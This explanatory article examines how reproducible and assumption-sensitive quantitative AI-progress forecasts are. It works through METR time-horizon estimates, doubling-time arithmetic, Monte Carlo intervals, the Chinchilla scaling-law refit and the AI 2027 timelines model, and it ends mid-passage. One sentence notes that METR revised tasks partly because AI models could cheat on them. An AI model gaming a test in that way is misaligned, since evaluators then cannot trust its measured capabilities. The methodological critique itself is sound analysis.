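# Reproducibility and Assumption-Dependence of Quantitative Forecasts of AI Progress

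## What a quantitative AI forecast is made of

A quantitative forecast of AI progress is a numerical prediction of what AI systems will be able to do and when. The number can be a date, a probability (such as a 10% chance by 2030) or a value on some scale, such as the top score on a test at the end of next year. Such forecasts predate the current AI boom. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec used an estimate of how many operations a brain performs per second to predict that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Forecasters have since built much larger models, and people in research, industry and government now plan around the results. How much weight a forecast deserves depends on whether someone else can get the same number from the same materials, how much the number changes under different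 reasonable assumptions, and how it compares with what then happens.

### From test results to a date

Most recent forecasting models start from measurements. One widely used series comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. It tracks the *time horizon* of AI models, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimated time horizons by timing skilled people on software tasks and recording how often each AI model finished the same tasks. The estimates were 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for its o3 (2025).

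To get from past measurements to a future date, the forecaster picks a *functional form*: the type of curve or equation, as distinct from the numbers put into it. The simplest choice is exponential growth, in which the time horizon doubles at regular intervals. The length of that interval is the *doubling time*, and the arithmetic is short:

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

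If the current horizon is 1 hour and the target is one working month, which Kwa and colleagues count as 167 hours, the horizon must double about 7.4 times. That takes about 52 months if each doubling takes 7 months, and about 30 months if each takes 4. The two forecasts use the same starting point, target and type of curve, but differ by about 22 months because they assume different doubling times.

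Real forecasts can be nearly this simple. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, or just under seven months, and their central estimate for reaching a horizon of one working month was mid-2029. METR's later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the horizon of the best public models in March 2025 at about an hour, and 52 months after that is July 2029. Using only the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, Kwa and colleagues put half the probability in 2027 or even late 2026, but they fitted that trend to only seven models.

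Steady doubling is a strong assumption. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, gives several reasons why the doubling time may change. Supplies of chips, money and energy may not keep growing at the same pace, which would slow the doublings. AI tools may speed up the work of AI researchers and engineers, by a factor that forecasters call *uplift*, which would make the doublings faster. Growth may also be *superexponential*, meaning that each doubling takes less time, or less added input, than the one before. The group argues this because an AI able to beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth can never reach. Its AI Futures Model, published in December 2025 to replace the AI 2027 timelines model, therefore tracks progress in *effective compute* (training computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency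 from better algorithms) and includes equations for how AI's own contribution to research affects the pace of further progress.

A *parameter* is any number that someone must supply to a model, whether they measured it or guessed it. The toy forecast has three. The AI Futures Model has 33, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which presents an alternative with 8. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its values rest on data and that the others are "intuitive guesses". Even the toy forecast's target is a guess about what length of task matters. A 50% success rate may also be too low for useful work. Kwa and colleagues found horizons four to six times shorter at 80% success, so a forecaster who requires 80% has to add between 2 and 2.6 doublings, or 14 to 18 months at 7 months per doubling.

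Because nobody knows the parameters exactly, forecasters often run a *Monte Carlo simulation*. They state a range for each input, draw a random value from each range, compute the date, and repeat this thousands of times to get a distribution of dates. Suppose the doubling time in the toy is equally likely to be anything from 4 to 7 months. Half the runs then finish within about 41 months, the *median*. A tenth finish in under 32 months and a tenth take more than 49, so 32 to 49 months is an 80% *interval*. Forecasters often report the same information as percentiles. Biological Anchors, a 2020 model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, estimated the computation needed for advanced AI from the human brain and from evolution. A review of published timelines by the research institute Epoch AI lists the model's 10th percentile as 2031, its median as 2052 and its 90th percentile as after 2100.

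A forecast's interval reflects only the sources of uncertainty included in its calculation. Kwa and colleagues ran a *sensitivity analysis*, which measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs or structure change. For each source of noise, such as the choice of tasks, the choice of models or the weighting, they altered their data at random 10,000 times and recomputed the date. The resulting 80% interval was about two years wide. (The paper gives the end of the range as mid-2030 in the discussion but mid-2031 in the introduction.) The interval leaves out future changes in the trend and whether test tasks resemble real work, although they thought these two accounted for most of their uncertainty.

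The last step is often a personal judgment about how far to adjust the model's output. Eli Lifland, who helped build the AI Futures Model, ran it with his own parameters and got a median of late 2030 for the full automation of coding. He then moved the median to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for data shortages, which the model leaves out. He had made a similar correction to the AI 2027 model, keeping his estimate at 2030 when the model gave December 2028, and he now thinks 2030 looks more right. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo intuitively expected earlier dates than the new model gave, but he mostly went with the model.

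Anyone who re-runs the code with Lifland's parameters should get late 2030. Lifland's published date, mid-2032, is his own adjustment to that result. He lists his reasons for the change, which readers can evaluate but cannot reproduce by running the code. Convergence Analysis, a research group, distinguishes *model-based* predictions, which are the output of an explicit quantitative model, from *judgement-based* ones, which may draw on models but are not the direct output of any. Lifland's published date is partly model-based and partly judgement-based.

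### A value on a date, or a date for a milestone

Some forecasts are about a measurable quantity on a fixed date, such as the best score on a named benchmark (a standard test for AI models) on 31 December. On that date, someone can look up the score and calculate the error. Other forecasts are about when a milestone will be reached. These can remain unresolved for decades, and someone has to decide what counts as reaching the milestone.

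The wording of a milestone can change a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that beat human workers at every task and 2116 for machines that could do so in every occupation. The two descriptions mean nearly the same thing. Forecasts can also appear to agree when they are about different milestones. METR's simpler model has a median of late 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI research and development, while Lifland's mid-2032 date is for automating coding alone.

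A growth curve can forecast either when a milestone will arrive or what the value will be on a given date. If the toy model starts in March 2025, its forecast horizon for November 2026, 20 months later, is about 7 hours with a 7-month doubling time and 32 hours with a 4-month doubling time. Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours that November, with a recent doubling time of about 3.6 months. That is much closer to the faster forecast, though METR used newer and harder tasks, so the two measurements are not quite comparable. From 27 hours, a horizon of one working month is 2.6 doublings away, or between nine and ten months at the recent pace. A forecaster can therefore learn a good deal about a milestone forecast before the milestone arrives, provided the model also gives values along the way.

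### Four ways to repeat a forecast

People who ask whether a forecast is reproducible may have any of four tests in mind. *A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics* (Dreber and Johannesson, 2023) names them in a scheme that fits AI forecasts well. Running the original code on the original data tests *computational reproducibility*, and writing new code from the published description tests *recreate reproducibility*. Testing *robustness* means analyzing the same data in other reasonable ways, and testing *replicability* means using new data.

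| What stays the same | What changes | What a failure suggests | Where it comes up below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | The person running them | Missing files, bugs, undocumented steps | Re-running published forecasts |
| Data and written description | The code | A description that omits or misstates a step | Re-running published forecasts |
| Data and question | The analysis: another reasonable curve, input or weighting | A result that rests on one choice among several | Measurement choices, growth curves, compute-based inputs, model structure |
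| Question | The data | A trend that has changed, or never held outside the sample | Tests on past data, one-time events, repeated surveys, the scored record of models and people |

Computer scientists and economists have used "reproducible" and "replicable" in opposite senses, as the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) documents. Here, *reproducibility* means getting the same result from the same data, code and assumptions, and *robustness* means getting a similar result from the same data after changing a reasonable analysis choice.

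Passing one of these tests is weak evidence of passing another. The best figures come from SCORE, a project in which 865 researchers checked published work in the social and behavioural sciences, summarised in the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Teams repeated the analyses of 143 papers on the same data and got the published result at least roughly for 74% of them and precisely for 54%. They got it precisely for 77% of papers where both data and code had been shared, but for only 11% where they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. For another 100 papers, independent analysts chose for themselves how to treat the data. Only 34% of their results fell within a narrow band around the original, although 74% of the analyses reached the same conclusion. When teams tested 164 papers with new data, the findings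 of 49% replicated.

Those rates are for social science papers from 2009 to 2018 and may not apply to AI forecasts. Still, the gap between 34% and 74% shows why it helps to decide in advance what counts as the same result. Someone checking code might consider two medians eight months apart a failure, while someone planning a decade ahead might consider them a success.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in METR's human completion times through to the final estimates. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The effects on the toy forecast are fairly similar in size. A 10% change in the 7-month doubling time moves the date by about 5 months, and a factor of 2.3 in the starting horizon, or 1.2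 doublings, moves it by about 8 months. The shift from the doubling time grows with each doubling needed, while the shift from the starting horizon stays fixed, so the doubling time would matter more for a target more than about twelve doublings away.

### Checking a forecast against events

New data take time to arrive, so forecasters also test their methods on old data. In a *backtest*, they fit a forecasting method to data up to some past date and score its predictions on what came after. In a *backcast*, they run a finished model backwards in time and compare it with the historical record. A backcast is usually the weaker test because the modellers may have adjusted the model to fit a record they already knew. Kwa and colleagues did something close to a backcast. They fitted a trend to 2023–2025 alone, without their shortest tasks, and found that it agreed with the trend since 2019.

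For yes-or-no questions, a common measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*: the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Lifland's 10th percentile for automated coding is mid-2027, which amounts to a 10% chance by then. His score on that question will be one of these:

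- If it happens by mid-2027: (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81
- If it does not: (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.21 if they say 70%, and a worse score of 0.25 if they exaggerate to 90%. Averaging scores over many questions shows who forecasts well. People selected for a strong record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions, are called *superforecasters*.

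Judging *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen, also requires many questions. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them occurs. Sarma and colleagues say the field still lacks the resolved forecasts needed for this check. A single milestone adds little evidence. If mid-2027 passes without an automated coder, Lifland scores 0.01 on that question and a sceptic who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.0001, a difference too small to show which of them understood AI better.

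## How measurement choices change the data being extrapolated

A time horizon is a statistical estimate. METR observes only whether an AI model passed or failed each attempt at each task, and it converts those results into hours through several steps of analysis, most of which it could reasonably have done differently. Some choices shift every model's horizon by about the same factor, which moves the whole trend line up or down. Others shift the horizons of early and late models by different factors, which changes the slope, and a long-range forecast depends mostly on the slope.

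### From passes and failures to hours

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks from three collections. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 157 come mostly from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that take from about a minute to 30 hours. The other five are eight-hour machine learning research problems from RE-Bench.

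METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled professionals. It pays them to do the task, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary mean would. Where it has no usable timing, it uses an expert's estimate. Each AI model then attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

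METR next fits a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and the fitting procedure finds h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Equivalently, the odds of success are (h ÷ t)^β. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of about 0.6. Its predicted odds of success are therefore about 10 to 1 on a 15-minute task (a 91% chance) and about 2 to 1 on a 4-hour task (66%).

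An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon, the task length at which a model is predicted to succeed 80% of the time, is about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6. It is not a separate measurement from the 50% horizon, because both are calculated from the same two fitted numbers. A flatter fitted curve widens the gap between them. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original paper, points out in a note on the method's limits for METR (2026) that a model's 80% horizon can even fall when the model gets better at hard tasks.

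Some tasks are closely related, such as building a small crossword and building a larger one. METR sorts the tasks into about 80 families and gives each task a weight of 1 ÷ √n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. METR fits h and β by maximising the weighted sum of S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p), where S is the share of attempts that the model passed.

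METR estimates the margin of error with a *bootstrap*. It randomly draws task families from its data, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, allowing repeats at each stage, and refits the curve. After many rounds, it reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. For Claude Opus 4.5, on an older set of tasks, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

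The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. The slope of that line gives the doubling time.

### Choices that move one model's score

In March 2026 METR published a note by Alexander Barry on how much METR's time-horizon results depend on choices of analysis. Barry tested this mostly on Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon. Opus 4.6 failed too few tasks to locate its limit well, and no task was longer than 30 hours. The assumed shape of the curve therefore mattered more for Opus 4.6 than for weaker models.

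Until 3 March, METR's code mistakenly included *regularization*, here a penalty on the square of β that made every curve shallower than the data warranted. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The penalty had lowered the weakest models' horizons and raised the strongest models', which made progress look slightly faster than it was.

Barry's other variations were all defensible, apart from one deliberate edit to the data that he made to show how the fit behaves. Their effects on Opus 4.6 were larger than that of the mistake:

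| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 12 h | about 1 h 10 min |
| Same method, counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 h | over 2 h |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Correction for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
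| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

Erasing a model's failures on short tasks can lower its 50% horizon, even though the edited record is strictly better than the real one. This happens because a steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, which AI models sometimes fail. Such a failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9 if the curve gives a 99.9% chance of success, but by only 2.3 if it gives 90%. The failures therefore make the fitted curve shallower, so it takes longer to fall to 50%, and there are too few very long tasks to offset this. Without those failures, the curve can stay high for longer and then drop steeply, which raises the 80% horizon and lowers the 50% horizon. Only Opus 4.6 showed a large drop in its 50% horizon. A single curve may also describe the whole range of tasks poorly, since Kwa and colleagues had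 noticed a jump in success rates between the tasks that take seconds and the HCAST tasks.

Barry tried eleven alternative ways of fitting the curve. Some allowed for a small failure rate on even the easiest tasks, and others smoothed the data without assuming a formula. Across the reasonable ones, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. To compare them, Barry left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted its results from the rest. The version with one slope shared by all models predicted best, and its 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 is about 30% below METR's.

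About 15% of the tasks are public, so companies may have trained on them. Excluding these tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, in either direction, but lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that drop comes from a few RE-Bench problems, including one that Opus 4.6 always solved and Opus 4.5 never did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also strong on similar problems elsewhere. Barry suspects that the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's measured horizon.

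Barry was least sure about noise in the human times. He estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. The most extreme values in noisy data are usually exaggerated, so the longest tasks probably take less time than METR's figures indicate, which would mean the strongest models' horizons are inflated. To estimate the size of this effect, Barry added more noise, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, but he could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

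Together, private tasks and the noise correction reduce the 12-hour estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes. The difference is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress at the pace METR measured for models since 2023. All these figures lie within METR's published interval, and Barry considers task selection, which the interval does cover, a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis.

### Choices that move the slope

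As in the toy forecast, an error in the slope shifts the forecast date more when the target is further away. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of one working month. Kwa and colleagues calculate that halving o1's horizon would delay the date of reaching one month by 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

Many measurement errors affect all models similarly. If the sampled tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the slope hardly changes. This is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon, and why their 95% interval for the doubling time, 166 to 240 days, is so much narrower than the intervals for individual models. The choice of people to time can also shift all horizons by much the same factor. On a few real fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took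 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, so measuring tasks in contractor hours instead of staff hours lengthens horizons by roughly a factor of ten. That is 3.3 doublings, which at seven months each would shift forecast dates by almost two years even if the slope stayed the same.

A measurement error changes the slope of the trend when it affects weak and strong models differently. Kwa and colleagues found an example when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software fixes for which annotators had estimated how long a human would take. The doubling time was about 70 days, against 143 days for models from the same period on METR's own tasks. Contractors averaged 33 minutes on four fixes that annotators had put at under 15 minutes, an estimate METR had converted to about 4 minutes. The estimates were much closer for longer fixes. Underestimating the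 times of only the easy tasks shortens the measured horizons of weak models, which makes the later rise look steeper. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon nearly eight times shorter on this set than on METR's tasks, while o1's was slightly longer.

METR's own January 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, also changed the slope of the trend. It added 73 tasks to the original 170, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, scoring was faulty or models could cheat. The doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for those released since 2024. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR reused the old scores for the three oldest models instead of retesting them.

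If we extrapolate from each version's estimate for Opus 4.5, using that version's post-2023 doubling time, a horizon of one working month is about 28 months away on the old tasks and 21 on the new ones. The higher starting point accounts for less than a month of that difference. *Time Horizon 1.1* attributes the change mainly to new tasks that differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, nevertheless presented the update as news that AI progress was much faster than METR had estimated. The new doubling time is within the old 95% interval, but that interval describes how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. Most of the tasks were the same, so the two estimates should have been closer than the interval suggests.

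METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests. On the same tasks, the switch raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 to 164 minutes and lowered o3's from 94 to 78. METR found no consistent pattern across models and attributes only a small part of the overall change to the software.

Long tasks are the weakest part of the data for estimating a recent slope. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks in the new set that take eight hours or more. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post by the LessWrong user shash42, points out that only 14 of the original tasks took between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were advancing. Kwa agrees that the shortage of long tasks had become a problem, and cites a colleague's point that a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The direction of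 that error is unclear. In the original paper, METR suspected that long tasks were longer than listed, because it discards the times of people who fail, but Barry's argument about extreme values suggests that they are shorter.

The choice of starting year matters too. The paper's 207-day doubling time falls to 172 days when the line starts in 2023 and leaves out the shortest tasks. In the first version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the recent trend was within 11% of the long-run one. In the revised version, which includes o3, it is about 20% faster. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, fits one line from 2019 and another from 2023. It also leaves out every model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. METR warned on its page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*,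 that measurements become unreliable at that level. Leaving these models out avoids bad data but may flatten the line a little, because the first models to cross the limit tend to be ahead of the trend.

### Letting difficulty vary

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Two statisticians at Berkeley tested that assumption on METR's public data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, began with the version in which all models share one slope and replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve f:

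log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Each AI has its own ability α, and all share β and f. The curve is a *spline*, made of smoothly joined pieces, and can bend anywhere as long as longer tasks never become easier.

Their other model uses *item-response theory*, which exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates together. In this model, the time humans take predicts a task's difficulty only on average, and each task and task family can be harder or easier than predicted. The model also allows for an AI's tendency to get similar results when it repeats a task. If repeated attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all passes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%, so METR learns much less from eight attempts at one task than from single attempts at eight different tasks.

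The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Within that range, task length is a weak predictor of how hard a task is for an AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and take up the same space on METR's chart.

To test whether the extra flexibility was worthwhile, Nguyen and Fithian fitted each model on four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, combining four proper scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks. Both their models beat the shared-slope model on all 12. Most of the improvement came from AIs of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs the curves nearly coincide, so the reanalysis barely changes the starting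 point of a forecast made today.

They also write that they do not challenge the exponential trend. None of the fits use release dates, so the growth over time is observed rather than assumed by the model. Their estimates of each AI's ability, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, so METR's chart may be a good record of ability on these tasks even where the times it gives in minutes are wrong.

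This matters more for forecasts that go beyond the longest tasks, because they depend on the relationship between human time and difficulty continuing to hold. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it must. If difficulty levels off somewhere past 30 hours, horizons could rise sharply with little gain in ability. If difficulty rises more steeply, horizons could stall while AI keeps improving.

### Units of capability

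A more general objection applies to every scale of AI capability, including exam-style test scores and rankings. Claiming that progress is speeding up requires comparing the size of this year's step with last year's, which takes a scale with equal units. Temperature has one, since the rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same as the rise from 20 to 30. Exam marks usually do not. Going from 40% to 50% might take a week of study, while going from 90% to 100% might take a year. Marks can rank candidates fairly reliably, but they cannot show how far apart the candidates are.

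Time horizons may also have this problem, because minutes are equal units of time but not necessarily equal units of ability. On the 1.1 tasks, the horizon rose from 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, that single upgrade was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which is hard to believe. Measured in doublings, it was an unremarkable 1.2. The same test results show exponential growth in minutes and steady growth in doublings, and the data do not determine which scale better represents ability. Part of the exponential growth may even reflect how people work, if the time they need multiplies with each step in difficulty.

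METR does not claim that doubling the horizon doubles capability, and Kwa says it does not double the degree of automation. An AI with twice the horizon may need human help half as often, but it will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. Kwa defends using the horizon more narrowly, to compare AI with people over a range of several orders of magnitude and to estimate the rate of improvement on software and research tasks.

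The objection barely affects a forecast that models will reach a 167-hour horizon on such tasks by a given date, because that forecast is about hours. It is more serious for a model that uses the horizon to predict how much AI will speed up research, because such a model has to convert horizon into uplift. Kwa says that measuring this conversion would require detailed records of the time people spend prompting an AI, waiting for it and checking its work.

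### How realistic the tasks are

Nathan Witkin criticized METR's work more broadly in *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer in January 2026. He argues that the results provide almost no evidence about whether dramatic AI scenarios will happen, because the tasks are contrived and the human times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. He grants that METR had been open about the contrived tasks, but says it had been less open about the sample.

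METR accepts much of the point about realism. Its tasks are self-contained, a program can score them, they involve no cooperation or competition with others, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. To estimate how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 features of messy real work, such as a changing environment or unclear criteria for success. Each additional feature lowered success rates by about 8 percentage points for tasks of the same length. But messiness had no visible effect on the trend. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by 40 points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and cleaner halves. The test covers a limited range, since the average task had 3.2 of the 16 features and none had more than 8. Writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15 by the same scoring.

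Kwa replies that errors in the human times would not change the long-run doubling time much, even if they grow with task length, because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. He adds that random noise in the human times had little effect in METR's sensitivity analysis. The timings matter far more for comparisons between AI and people. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines the horizon as the task length at which an AI's success rate falls below that of METR's human testers. If better-paid people could do twice as well on the longest tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon under this definition drops to 35.9 minutes. The estimated date for AI to match people moves much less, from early to late 2026.

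METR has also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the time horizons differ widely. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. A commenter at Transformer argues that such results are weak corroboration because other benchmarks have equally unrealistic tasks, often rely on guessed human times, and are targets that AI companies train for. The SWE-bench Verified result supports the concern about guessed times, because the guesses made its doubling time look much shorter.

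## Re-running published forecasts from their data and code

Re-running a Monte Carlo simulation gives a slightly different forecast each time, even with the same data, assumptions and code. Anyone checking a forecast therefore needs to know how much the result can vary by chance alone.

### How much chance can explain

The *standard error* of a simulated median is its typical distance from the median that an unlimited number of runs would give. It is approximately

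standard error ≈ 1 ÷ (2 × f × √n)

Here n is the number of runs, and f is the density of simulated dates near the median, measured as the share of runs per calendar year. For a bell-shaped distribution, the formula simplifies to 1.25 × s ÷ √n, where s is the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 5 years and 10,000 runs, the standard error of the median is 0.063 years, or about three weeks. The standard error of the 90th percentile is larger, about a month, because fewer runs land near it. An estimated probability of 30% has a standard error of about half a percentage point.

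The formula still works when forecast dates have a long tail of late results, as they usually do. In *Timelines Forecast*, the model behind AI 2027, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) measured the effect of several changes with 5,000 simulations each. Lifland warned that the results were not precise to within a month or two, and the formula gives about the same figure for a distribution as wide as theirs.

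Forecasters can remove even this variation by publishing the *random seed*, the number from which a program generates its random draws. They should also use a fixed start date. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (June 2025), the physicist and blogger titotal noticed that the AI 2027 code seemed to start each simulation on the current date, so the same code might give a different answer a month later. None of this can move a median by a year, so when a re-run misses by that much, there must be a problem with the data, the code or the description.

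### The Chinchilla scaling law

A *scaling law* is a formula that predicts how well an AI model will perform from its size and the amount of training data. Several AI forecasts rely on one that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, usually called the Chinchilla law after the model they trained to test it:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of *weights*, the internal values that training adjusts, and D is the number of *tokens*, or pieces of text, in the training data. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became.

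Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models and used three methods to work out how to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more data. Two methods implied about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio the team used for Chinchilla. The third, which fitted the formula above, implied about 70.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the third method at Epoch AI. They had to recover the data from a scatter plot in the original paper. They converted the page to SVG, a format that stores each point's position and colour as text. The position gave a model's size and training computation, and the colour gave its loss to within about 0.01. This produced 245 training runs, of which they set aside five with unusually little data for their size. They then fitted the same formula to the other 240:

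| | Hoffmann's team | Refitted | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| Best tokens per weight at Chinchilla's scale | about 70 | about 20 | |

B is five times larger in the new fit, yet the two formulas give similar predictions within the range of the data. At 100 billion tokens, E plus the data term is 2.00 with the original values and 2.01 with the new ones. The difference grows with extrapolation: with unlimited model size and data, the loss levels off at 1.69 in the original formula and 1.82 in the new one.

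The original margins of error were also suspiciously narrow. The best model size grows as a power of the computing budget, and Hoffmann's team put the exponent between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues got an 80% interval about 50 times as wide. Since margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of observations, the original precision would have required about 2,500 times as much data, or some 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500.

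Rounding explained most of the poor fit. The paper gave β as 0.28, but comments in the manuscript's source file gave the more exact 0.2849. Using the rounded value inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The rest came from the fitting program, as Hoffmann's team confirmed after the first version of the replication appeared. The program averaged the errors across training runs instead of adding them. This made the total hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped before it reached the best fit. The same thing happened each time the team refitted the formula to resampled data, so the estimates barely moved from their starting values and looked extremely precise.

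When the program runs to completion, the third method agrees with the other two. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original analysis against further changes and also found that its practical advice holds up. The advice held up largely because Hoffmann's team had also reached it by two other methods. A forecaster who extrapolated the published formula would not have had that protection. The corrected fit is also much less certain than the original appeared to be. For models trained with 10²⁶ or more arithmetic operations, it is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per weight.

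### How the AI 2027 model works

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. Its accompanying timelines model forecasts when a leading AI company will have a *superhuman coder*. Lifland and Jurkovic define this as an AI agent that completes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power.

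The first of the model's two methods, *time horizon extension*, starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder would need on tasks like METR's was 10 working years, while Jurkovic's was six weeks. These targets are about 16 and 10 doublings away. Both forecasters used a median doubling time of 4.5 months, so steady doubling would take 73 months to reach Lifland's target and 45 to reach Jurkovic's.

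Lifland gave a 45% chance to steady doubling, 45% to superexponential growth, and 10% to growth that slows down. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, which cuts his 73 months under steady doubling to 37. The model then adds about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models internally than they release.

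All these durations are in months of progress at the 2024 pace. To convert them to calendar time, the simulation raises uplift as AI gets closer to the target. In Lifland's median case, uplift rises from about 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. It speeds up only algorithmic progress, which the model counts as half of AI progress in 2024. The other half comes from more computing power.

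The second method, *benchmarks and gaps*, first estimates when AI will reach a score of 1.5 on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research problems. Lifland and Jurkovic thought the best human would score about that much. The model then adds the time needed to close each remaining gap between doing well on RE-Bench and doing the real job. Except for the first gap, longer tasks, Lifland's estimates were lower than those of forecasters at the company FutureSearch:

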